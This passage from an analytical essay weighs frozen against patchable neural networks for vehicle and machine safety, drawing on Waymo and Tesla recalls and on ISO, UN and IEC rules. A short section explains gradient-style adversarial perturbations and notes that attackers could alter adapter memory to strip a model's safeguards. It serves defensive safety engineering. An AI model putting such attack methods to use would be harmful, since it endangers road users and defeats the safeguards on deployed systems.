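The same approach works less well on a motorway. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with the same reaction time and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 84 metres to stop. At that range the monitor has to distinguish a lorry tyre from a plastic bag, and a stationary lorry from a sign above the road, because if the car brakes for everything, the vehicle behind may hit it. The monitor therefore has to interpret the scene, which is the task the network was meant to perform.

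Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception without AI is difficult, so they allow the guard to use AI too, provided that it is diverse from the main system. But a learned guard raises the problem of independence again, since two networks with different designs can still perform poorly on the same scenes.

A monitor could instead check only whether the input resembles the training data, without interpreting the scene. This requires a describable range of normal inputs, which is harder to define for generative models. The monitor's judgement is also learned, since what counts as normal depends on the data. Koopman observes that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases, so the network's own confidence is a poor warning, and he regards the problem as far from solved.

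Researchers have made some progress with changes that affect many inputs at once. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) build on SafeML, a method that detects when the inputs in service differ statistically from the training data and adjusts confidence in the network accordingly. They feed the result into a Bayesian network, a model of how causes and effects influence one another's probabilities, to estimate the safety of the whole system as it runs. This kind of statistical comparison can detect fog, but it is less suited to detecting a strange object that appears in a few frames, because so few frames hardly alter the statistics.

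Measuring the conditions directly avoids part of the learned task, because a light meter can detect darkness without having been trained on it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for an automated valet parking system whose object detector triggers the emergency brake. The monitor takes readings such as illumination, rainfall and visibility in fog, which it sorts into five classes, the lowest being less than 60 metres. It combines these readings with evidence about the detector's training data, robustness and testing to calculate how far to trust the detector at that moment and how uncertain that estimate is.

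The designers still have to decide which readings are safe, and they can use machine learning to do so. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used decision trees, which learn if-then rules from data, to refine the limits from simulation runs. In their example, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD. Another rule, under the same conditions of light, fog and sun, puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside it if rainfall does not exceed 1.84 cm per hour. No engineer would write that second rule by hand for a parking system, and it probably reflects which simulations happened to run. The rules are short enough for someone to notice this kind of problem. However, limits on weather and light will not catch an unfamiliar input such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume on a clear day.

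The last resort is human help. Conventional cars rely on their drivers to notice when conditions exceed what the car can handle, but an automated vehicle has to enforce its own limits. Robotaxi companies partly restore the human role with remote assistants, whom Koopman considers essential to safety. But an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and a car at 50 km/h covers almost 280 metres in 20 seconds. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already stopped or at least slowed down, and the car must first detect that it needs help.

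Runtime monitors are most convincing for slow machines that can stop safely and whose hazards a simple sensor can measure. In a car on a public road, the monitor will probably contain a neural network of its own, and some of that network's insufficiencies will be discovered only in service.

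## The case for keeping the network patchable

When a manufacturer finds that a network in service handles some situation badly, it will want to correct the network. On a third view, a network that nobody can correct becomes less safe as it ages, because its weights stay the same while roads, machines and attackers change and people learn more about its flaws. The manufacturer should therefore keep the network patchable and accept the work of assuring its safety again for each patch.

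### How a fixed network ages

Suppose that cargo bicycles make up 0.1% of the road users a car encounters when it goes on sale, and that the car's network misses 5% of these bicycles. The network then misses a cargo bicycle once in every 20,000 encounters with road users. If the bicycles' share doubles every year, it reaches 1.6% after four years, and the network misses one in every 1,250 encounters, even though it still detects 95% of cargo bicycles.

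The car changes too. Its camera lens becomes hazy, and its suspension sags until the camera points slightly lower. If the supplier stops making that camera, the replacement may render colours differently. Each change moves the images a little further from those in the training data.

Knowledge of a network's flaws can grow much faster. In the earlier example of a heavy tail, testing found only about 1,000 of 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and a car meets each kind once per billion km on average. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 km a year would cover 500 million km and meet about 39,000 kinds in its first year (1 − e^−0.5 ≈ 39%). Developers can retrain a patchable network on all of these at once, at some risk of introducing new errors. If the network is frozen, they can only add the situations to a list of known hazards.

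### Waymo and the school buses

US law requires carmakers to fix safety defects free of charge through a formal recall, even if the fix is a software update. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Some of its cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights, then driven on before the lights went off or the bus's stop arm folded away. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had already designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so the software sometimes treated the car as an obstruction to the bus and moved the car on.

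The first known event took place on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It updated the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo said every car had it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

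At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer, which no change to the network's weights would have corrected. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

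Waymo could probably have fixed the original defect even if the network's weights had been frozen. The cars responded correctly to the bus at first, then went wrong when the software prioritized getting out of its way. A rule in ordinary code could keep a car stopped while the bus's lights flash, whatever the network predicts. Waymo's remedy changed that same priority, though the recall report does not specify whether any weights also changed.

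Such a rule would not help a car that failed to recognise the bus. In that case, Waymo would have had to keep its cars away from school buses. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Tesla's Autopilot

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, 2023). Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

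NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with the steering feature switched on. It then analysed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant, of which 13 were fatal. In 211 of the 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

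Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on 5 December 2023 to issue a recall. It began sending the update over the air about a week later, 28 months after the investigation opened. Nearly all of that time went into establishing that there was a defect and agreeing on a remedy, and being able to patch the network does not speed up either step.

An over-the-air update does not reach every car either. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars by January 2026, leaving 23,728 without the remedy more than two years after the rollout began.

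NHTSA doubted that the remedy was adequate and opened a further inquiry in April 2024, citing 20 crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

Tesla could probably have issued the same remedy even if the weights of the network that interprets the road had been frozen. The remedy made the warnings more prominent, added checks that the driver was paying attention, and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. None of this improves a car's ability to detect a parked fire engine. The recall relied on drivers to compensate when the car fails to detect such a hazard. If they can't do so reliably, the remaining options are to retrain the network or restrict where Autopilot works.

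### An unchanging target

Attackers also learn about a network's flaws, and can search for them deliberately. One method is to find a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output. Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. Random noise that shifts each pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, and typically changes the total by about 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the total, raising it by 5 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05). The two images would look about equally noisy to a person. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with the weights can still calculate which way to shift each pixel.

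An attacker without the weights can experiment on a purchased copy. Deterministic inference makes this easier, because any change in the output must come from the change in the input. Once an attack works, it works on every copy that receives the same input until the manufacturer changes something. If the weights are hard-wired and nothing around them changes, the attack will keep working for the life of the product.

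A manufacturer that learns of an attack can train a patchable network to resist it. A routine update without such training may leave the weakness in place, because an attack on one network often works on another that learned from similar data. The blog post *AI baked into silicon* compares hard-wired chips to models that anyone can download, because the maker can neither withdraw nor correct flawed copies of either. The post concludes that thorough safety testing has to come before production, but acknowledges that today's methods are far from comprehensive.

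Intel faced a similar problem in 1994, when the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that its Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. A table built into the chip lacked five needed entries, and Intel could not rewrite it in chips it had already sold. The company at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After an outcry, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked and took a charge of $475 million. Programmers found a way to avoid the fault in software. If the divisor began with one of five risky patterns of digits, a program could multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which avoided the missing entries without changing the answer. This worked because engineers knew exactly which inputs were at risk, which nobody knows for a large neural network.

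### Corrections around a frozen core

Defenders of freezing reply that the network is only one part of a product, and that the manufacturer can correct a lot by changing the other parts. Some flaws may not need correcting. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

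Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is usually the quickest way to correct a flaw that does matter. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove into a section it could not safely cross. Waymo responded the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

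This works only for conditions the operator can identify in advance, which can be hard, as Waymo found at freeway construction sites. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to deal with closures, but in May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software to recognise construction zones better, and resumed freeway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

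The incidents continued. Eight more occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, only days after another software update, which Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported. Patching had not solved the problem after several attempts. Keeping the cars off freeways does prevent these incidents, but passengers lose the service. (Waymo could do this overnight because it owns its cars. A carmaker would be taking away a function that its customers had paid for.)

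Narrowing the operational design domain only slightly weakens the claim that the network is frozen, because test results for the remaining conditions still apply. Engineers must recalculate the network's average failure rate, though, because a car no longer allowed on freeways encounters a different mix of inputs.

A manufacturer can keep more of the service running by tightening a runtime monitor, but the car may then stop too often. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error in one scene in 100,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors but stops the car needlessly in one scene in 10,000. Engineers then tighten the monitor until it catches 99% of the errors but stops the car needlessly in one scene in 1,000. Over a million scenes, the tighter monitor catches about one more error and causes 900 more needless stops. This change may make sense for a warehouse truck but be a terrible choice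 for a car on a motorway.

A monitor also cannot catch errors that its sensors and rules miss, or supply the correct action when it blocks a wrong one. Engineers can tighten the monitor without changing the network's weights, but they then have to redo the part of the safety case that relied on the monitor's old error rates. If the monitor itself contains a network that they retrain, the product is no longer frozen in any useful sense.

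Changing the pre-processing, which prepares the network's input, is the fix most like the Pentium workaround. Engineers can brighten a dim image, adjust the colours from a replacement camera or blur out the fine patterns that some attacks use. These changes can correct for an ageing sensor, but the network still won't recognise a kind of vehicle it never learned.

Freezing a network provides less assurance if engineers can still change its pre-processing. If *p* is the pre-processing and *f* the network, the product computes *f*(*p*(*x*)) for each input *x*. Replacing *p* can change the output for any image that the new version processes differently, even though the weights in *f* stay the same. A formal proof about *f* still applies if the processed images stay within the inputs it covers, but test results for the complete product may no longer be valid.

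Adapters, the small add-on sets of weights that HC1 accepts, can correct more because they change the network's own calculations. In the earlier example, the adapter adds *B*(*Ax*) to the network's result, where *Ax* is 16 numbers. The result stays the same when all 16 are exactly zero, but that almost never happens with an ordinary input, so a new adapter changes nearly every result at least slightly. An adapter could teach a network to recognize a new road sign design, for example, but 16 numbers may be too few for a larger skill, and no adapter can supply information that the camera does not capture.

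A product that accepts new adapters after deployment is therefore no longer a frozen model, even though its hard-wired weights stay the same. The adapter memory is also a target for attack. *AI baked into silicon* predicts that attackers with enough resources could alter this memory on HC1 to remove a model's safeguards, and that once someone finds a method, it will spread.

Replacing the chip can correct anything that retraining can, if the new network fits the old chip's space, power supply and cooling, but it takes longer. Taalas's two months cover only the step from finished weights to a working chip, whereas Waymo took 18 days from its decision to deploy the school-bus fix to the last updated car. Waymo could at least swap chips at its depots. Tesla would have had to bring two million cars into workshops, which is two million hours of work at one hour per car. Until the chips are replaced,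 the cars either stay off the road or drive with a known fault.

This option weakens the claim of freezing the least. Each chip holds one frozen model with its own complete set of evidence, much like the succession of frozen models that aviation regulators expect. For some years, though, the fleet would contain both versions, and the manufacturer would have to support two safety cases.

### The risks of an update channel

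All of these corrections except replacing the chip need a way to change a product in service, and an attacker may be able to use it too. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep's entertainment system over the mobile phone network. From there they rewrote the software on a chip that could send commands to the brakes and steering. The chip accepted the new software because it did not check for a digital signature. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and corrected the weakness with a software update, so the repair also depended on being able to rewrite the software. Checking signatures would have blocked this attack, but someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could send malicious software to the whole fleet.

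A manufacturer can also send out a bad release by mistake, as Waymo did when it introduced its school-bus defect. Freezing the software in July 2025 would have kept the defect out of Waymo's cars, but freezing it in late September would have left the defect in place.

Releasing an update to a few cars first helps catch frequent faults but is much less useful for rare ones. Suppose a new release causes one dangerous event per 100,000 km, and the manufacturer tries it on 30 cars that each drive 200 km a day. Together they cover 6,000 km a day, so the first event will take about 17 days on average. If the fault occurs once per million km, the average wait is more than five months. A manufacturer that waits that long before every full release loses much of the speed that makes patching attractive.

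A manufacturer could limit what the update channel can change. A car might accept only signed messages that narrow the conditions in which it may drive (its ODD), with its weights and the rest of its software locked. A thief with the signing key could then strand the fleet, which would be dangerous if the cars stopped on a motorway, but could not install a network that ignores stop signs. Such a channel could have carried Waymo's flood restrictions on the day of the incident, but not the June update that improved the recognition of construction zones. Without updates of that kind, the cars could not have been any safer when they returned to the freeway than when they left it.

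## What automotive standards and rules give credit for

Assessors and authorities rarely ask for less evidence when a carmaker freezes a network, even though the carmaker gives up the option of correcting it later. Before a car goes on sale, a frozen network needs almost all the evidence that a patchable one needs. Freezing saves work afterwards because the carmaker doesn't have to produce that evidence again, and it saves more in Europe than in the United States.

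### Weights under ISO 26262

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, give each hazard a level from A to D. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. At level D, random hardware faults must cause the hazard fewer than ten times in a billion hours of operation. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, explains that software has no such limit. For software, the level determines which methods developers use to write and check the code, such as following coding guidelines and deliberately injecting faults.

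Weights fit awkwardly into this scheme. They most resemble calibration data, the standard's term for values that engineers load into a finished program, such as an engine's idling speed. Engineers have to document the purpose and valid range of each value. They can't do this for weights, because nobody can state the purpose of one weight among millions. Engineers also have to provide a way to detect accidental changes, which is easy for a frozen network. The car can regularly compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compare it with the one recorded at release. This still works if the carmaker replaces the weights, since each new version can come with its own checksum, but it fails if the network learns in service.

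ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification that extends ISO 26262, covers the trained model, including its weights, while conventional code around the model, such as a program that prepares the input, stays under ISO 26262 (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*). According to the testing company UL, the specification adapts the parts of ISO 26262 on system development, software and supporting processes. The hardware part is not on UL's list, so the limits on random hardware faults apply to a chip that runs a network as they do to any other chip.

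Hard-wired weights help only a little with those limits, because engineers can already protect weights stored in memory. Consider a network with 25 million weights of eight bits each, which fills 200 megabits of memory. If stray particles flip 1,000 bits per megabit in a billion hours, a bit somewhere in the weights flips about every 5,000 hours. That is 20,000 times the level D limit. Most of these flips would make no noticeable difference to the output, but the engineers would have to show this. In practice they use error-correcting memory, which repairs single flips by storing eight extra bits for every 64. Hard-wiring the weights makes those extra bits unnecessary.

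Deterministic inference helps detect faults. If a car runs a stored test image through a deterministic network at start-up, even one wrong bit in the output reveals a fault. Skoglund and colleagues include such test patterns among the checks for a network that estimates a car battery's charge.

ISO 26262 puts more weight on timing than on identical outputs, since software designers have to estimate the longest time their program will need. This estimate is manageable for many vision networks, whether or not their weights are frozen, because they perform the same number of calculations on every image. It is harder for language models because the length of their output varies. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers the hazard of a language model that steers too late and finds that the existing solutions in the automotive standards are incomplete for it.

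ISO 26262 has one provision that gives direct credit for leaving a component unchanged, the "proven in use" argument. It lets a carmaker substitute a component's service record for some of the usual development evidence if the component and its conditions of use have stayed essentially the same. Level D requires about 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident, which gives 70% confidence that the true rate is below one per billion hours (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.3). A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would take four years to reach that total. Level B requires a tenth as many hours, or about five months for the same fleet. A carmaker that replaced a network's weights every month would struggle to reach either total.

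For a network, though, this credit is less useful than it looks. The first cars need a full safety case anyway, because they have no service record. Hours driven in California are weak evidence of how the network will perform in a Norwegian winter. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a clean record under it would not show that the network can recognise a pedestrian in a bulky costume.

### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

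ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals mainly with functional insufficiencies of that kind. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) counts 49 requirements in the specification, across clauses 7 to 15. No law requires carmakers to meet them.

The work begins when the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle pass safety requirements to the team that develops the network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network. This difficult step has not been done for cars that drive themselves while a person stands by to take over. Neither freezing nor determinism makes it easier.

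The team then refines the requirements, describes the inputs the network will receive, chooses a design and assembles the data (clauses 9 to 11). Freezing the network does not reduce the evidence required at these steps, because conventional developers finish training before release whether or not they intend to retrain later.

Clauses 12 and 13 then cover verification and safety analysis. Each test needs a criterion for passing, and determinism makes that criterion easier to apply. If the outputs vary slightly between runs, a borderline test can pass once and fail the next time, so the team has to repeat it and argue from the average. Freezing the network keeps the results from going out of date.

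The safety argument ties all this evidence together (clause 8), and the carmaker has to keep reviewing it after the car goes on sale. ISO's clause on operation provides for "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument" and for the collection of data from the field. Skoglund and colleagues explain that training data reflect only the conditions in which they were collected, so monitoring in service has to check that the assumptions still hold. Freezing the network doesn't remove this need. Their battery, for example, will age, and a frozen network that learned only from new cells might misjudge the charge in old ones and let the car overcharge them, which can start a fire.

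When monitoring reveals a new risk, the carmaker evaluates it and chooses a countermeasure. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate heading for one option, "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". A network that learned in service would retrain and redeploy itself without re-validation or re-approval, and no clause or annex of the specification is devoted to such networks. A policy of not learning in service is therefore closer to a starting assumption than to something that earns credit. Locking the weights goes further because it also prevents the carmaker from retraining the network, leaving only the other countermeasures.

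### A stop-sign detector, worked through

Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025) for BSI, the British standards body. The paper applies the specification to a stop-sign detector in a car that drives itself on UK roads. A neural network draws boxes around traffic signs in the camera images and labels them.

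The engineers start from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derive three requirements for the network. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames with one within 80 metres of the car, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and keep false detections below a limit. The engineers then combine all three into a single measure, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and must be at least 0.90.

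The engineers have about 52,000 training images from German roads. They remove the signs that British roads don't have, and use generative AI to add rain because too few of the images show heavy rain. Training starts from the weights of a network that an automated truck had used. The engineers train many candidates and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. People who took no part in the development assemble the verification images, including difficult combinations such as fog with a half-hidden sign. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

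Hawkins lists thirteen work products, which are the documents and components the team must produce. The list covers only the work done before the car enters service. Hawkins does not discuss freezing, but the requirements behind each work product show what freezing would change. The table covers the whole life of the car and compares a detector with permanently fixed weights to the same detector in a car that accepts new weights.

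| Work product | With frozen weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input space definition | Harder | It has to anticipate new signs and conditions for the life of the car |
| AI safety requirements | Unchanged | The 95% target comes from the vehicle and the road |
| Known insufficiencies | Harder | Retraining can't remove any of them after release |
| AI system architecture | Harder | Other components have to cope with flaws that appear in service |
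| Development process | Unchanged | Training ends before release in both cases |
| Implemented network | Easier | The team builds one version and maintains no others |
| Dataset life cycle | Unchanged | It still has to take in flaws seen in service, for the next model |
| Evidence from the dataset life cycle | Unchanged | The images need the same checks |
| Dataset safety analyses | Unchanged | Missing rain is the same gap in either case |
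| Dataset requirements | Unchanged | They follow from the safety requirements |
| Verification report | Easier | The results for the network stay valid |
| Integrated AI system | Unchanged | Other software still changes around the network |
| Validation report | Unchanged | Those changes can still require new tests of the whole system |

The two easier items are a weak argument for freezing, since a carmaker with a patchable network could save the same work by never sending an update. The three harder items are a bigger problem for freezing because they add work before release. One objective of the design phase is to find architectural measures against insufficiencies discovered after deployment. If the weights are locked, the team can't leave part of this to retraining and has to build something else into the car, such as a map of stop signs that makes the car stop even where the network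 fails to detect a sign.

Freezing has more to offer at a step that Hawkins mentions only briefly. Engineers have to identify how the computers used in development differ from the one in the car, and evaluate what the difference does to safety. Scholz and colleagues did this for a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from its currents and voltages, replacing a physical sensor. Moving the network onto a car's processor takes several steps, and each can add an error. The team's budget was

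*E*(import) + *E*(quantization) + *E*(optimization) + *E*(code) ≤ 1 degree,

where quantization means storing the numbers with fewer digits. One degree corresponds to an error of about 0.017 in the network's outputs, which are the sine and cosine of the angle. After conversion, more than 95% of the errors lay within 0.005.

That is a comfortable margin, though the budget is a maximum and the figure leaves out the worst 5%. The team also assumed that the last step, generating the code, introduced no error. Determinism and frozen weights both save work when converting the network. If inference is deterministic, the conversion error for a given input is fixed, so engineers can measure it once. If the weights are frozen, they convert the network once, whereas a patchable network needs a new conversion and new measurements for every version. Scholz and colleagues hold that any update to a model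 must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions.

Scholz and colleagues also found that the network coped well with noise and brief dropouts, but a constant offset in the sensor readings could push its error beyond the tolerance of 3 degrees. They tried four detectors meant to raise an alarm when inputs no longer resembled the training data. At the largest offset, the best of them flagged only about 65% of the samples. They suggest having the rest of the system check the readings for plausibility. They also suggest training the network on data with such offsets, which a carmaker can't do once the weights are locked.

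### Cybersecurity and software updates

UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates set out what a carmaker must be able to do for cars already on the road. The European Union has applied both to all new cars since July 2024.

Under Regulation 155, an authority audits the carmaker's processes and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The carmaker has to watch for attacks and new weaknesses throughout the life of its vehicles, deal with them within a reasonable time, and report to the authority at least once a year. Locked weights help with part of this, because an intruder can't rewrite weights that are part of the chip. Tampering with the parameters of important functions, such as braking, is among the threats that an annex to the regulation requires the carmaker to consider.

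Regulation 155 does not oblige a carmaker to respond to a weakness by changing the weights, so a network that nobody can update could comply if the carmaker has another response. The hard case is a sticker that makes every copy of a network misread a stop sign. Authorities might disagree about whether this is a cyberattack, since the attacker never touches the car's electronics. If they decide it is, the carmaker could add a check against a map, restrict where the car drives itself, or replace the chip. A carmaker that could only replace the chip might have trouble persuading an authority that two years of workshop visits is a reasonable response time.

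Regulation 156 applies only to vehicles that permit software updates, so it does not require anyone to make weights updatable. A carmaker that sends updates needs a system for managing them. The carmaker must know which software version is in each car, determine before each release whether the update affects safety or anything an authority has approved, and protect the update against tampering. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

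The regulation's definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so ordinary stored weights fall under these rules. A carmaker that never changes the weights avoids the analysis that each new version would need. But it will almost certainly want to update the navigation, the battery controller and much else, so it needs the management system anyway.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

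In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different UN agreements on vehicles. One is a global technical regulation, and the other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

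Under the UN's global rules for driverless vehicles, carmakers will have to run an audited safety management system, carry out credible tests and present structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on its performance in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The global regulation calls for virtual, track and real-road tests, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contains no single performance threshold. Japan's representative said in March that the texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

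Under this approach, a safety case about a frozen network is easier to keep up to date, but monitoring will keep turning up flaws, and the carmaker has to show that the risk is still reasonable despite them. The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a carmaker to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. A car with hard-wired weights would have to meet that standard in its tenth year with its original network, or drive itself in fewer places.

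Two proposals from October 2026, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs, could change how much freezing and determinism are worth. The Netherlands suggested that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that updated models would not need re-approval. If regulators agree, freezing will lose much of its advantage in Europe. Japan said that the behaviour of end-to-end driving systems is difficult to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is difficult to find, and asked whether such systems need their own requirements. Japan has so far proposed only a way of discussing the problem, but a requirement to reproduce a car's decisions from its logs would give deterministic inference explicit credit for the first time.

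### Approval before sale and self-certification

How much a carmaker gains by avoiding changes depends on who has to approve them. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. If the carmaker later changes something the approval covers, it has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. New weights for a network that steers or brakes may well require this, so keeping the weights fixed can save the carmaker months as well as fees.

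American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, does not approve cars before sale. None of those standards sets requirements for a neural network's weights. NHTSA can test cars after they go on sale, investigate defects and compel a recall. A carmaker can therefore release new weights without seeking approval, so freezing the weights saves only the carmaker's own engineering work.

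The global technical regulation may narrow this gap, but slowly. The United States supported the text, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* sought public comment to help shape the government's position on the draft. A country that votes for a global regulation must consider it for national law but need not adopt it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may add chapters on safety cases and on improvements after deployment. Comments are open until July 2027. For now, an American carmaker that writes a safety case for a frozen network does so by choice, or because a customer or an insurer wants one.

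### Evidence that would settle the question

Companies can already pay for an assessment under ISO/PAS 8800, for example from TÜV Rheinland. A carmaker and an assessor could most usefully publish an assessment of the same network before and after retraining, with the hours spent on each work product. Freezing would be worth a great deal to the carmaker if the second round took nearly as many hours as the first, but little if the team could reuse most of the work products. An assessor could also compare locked and patchable versions of one network and report whether the locked version needed extra safeguards before release, as the stop-sign example suggests.

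Such figures may be slow to appear. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve people in the first round of their study and found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations mostly lacked formal procedures for following it. An approval authority's decision on hard-wired weights would be more useful than any number of assessments, because only an authority can decide whether a carmaker that cannot change its network has an adequate response to attacks under Regulation 155.

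ISO has marked the specification for revision. A new edition could specify which work products a carmaker may reuse when the weights stay the same but the camera or processor changes.

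## What industrial standards and machinery law give credit for

Factory and warehouse machines come under their own standards and, in Europe, under a law that excludes road vehicles. From 20 January 2027 this law, the Machinery Regulation, will require an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". No authority has yet decided whether that phrase covers a network that stopped learning before sale. If it doesn't, freezing could spare a manufacturer the whole outside assessment, a bigger saving before sale than any carmaker gets from freezing.

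### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, grades safety functions, which are things a system does to bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there, such as stopping a driverless truck before it hits a person. The grade, or safety integrity level (SIL), limits how often the function may fail. For a function needed no more than about once a year, the limit is a probability of failure each time it is needed. For one needed more often or continuously, the limit is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

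| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the truck's emergency brake has to meet SIL 2, and 1,000 trucks each run for 4,000 hours a year. That is 4 million hours in total, so the limit is four dangerous failures a year across the fleet. Engineers calculate the expected number from the failure rates of the sensors, processors and valves. They assign no failure rate to software, as under ISO 26262, so the calculation leaves out cases where the network fails to detect a person behind a stack of boxes.

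The current edition, from 2010, rates software techniques at each SIL. Two of them sound relevant to neural networks, and the standard recommends against both from SIL 2 upwards. "Artificial intelligence fault correction" means using AI to work out a response to a fault while the system is running. "Dynamic reconfiguration" means the system rearranges its software on the hardware that still works after a part breaks.

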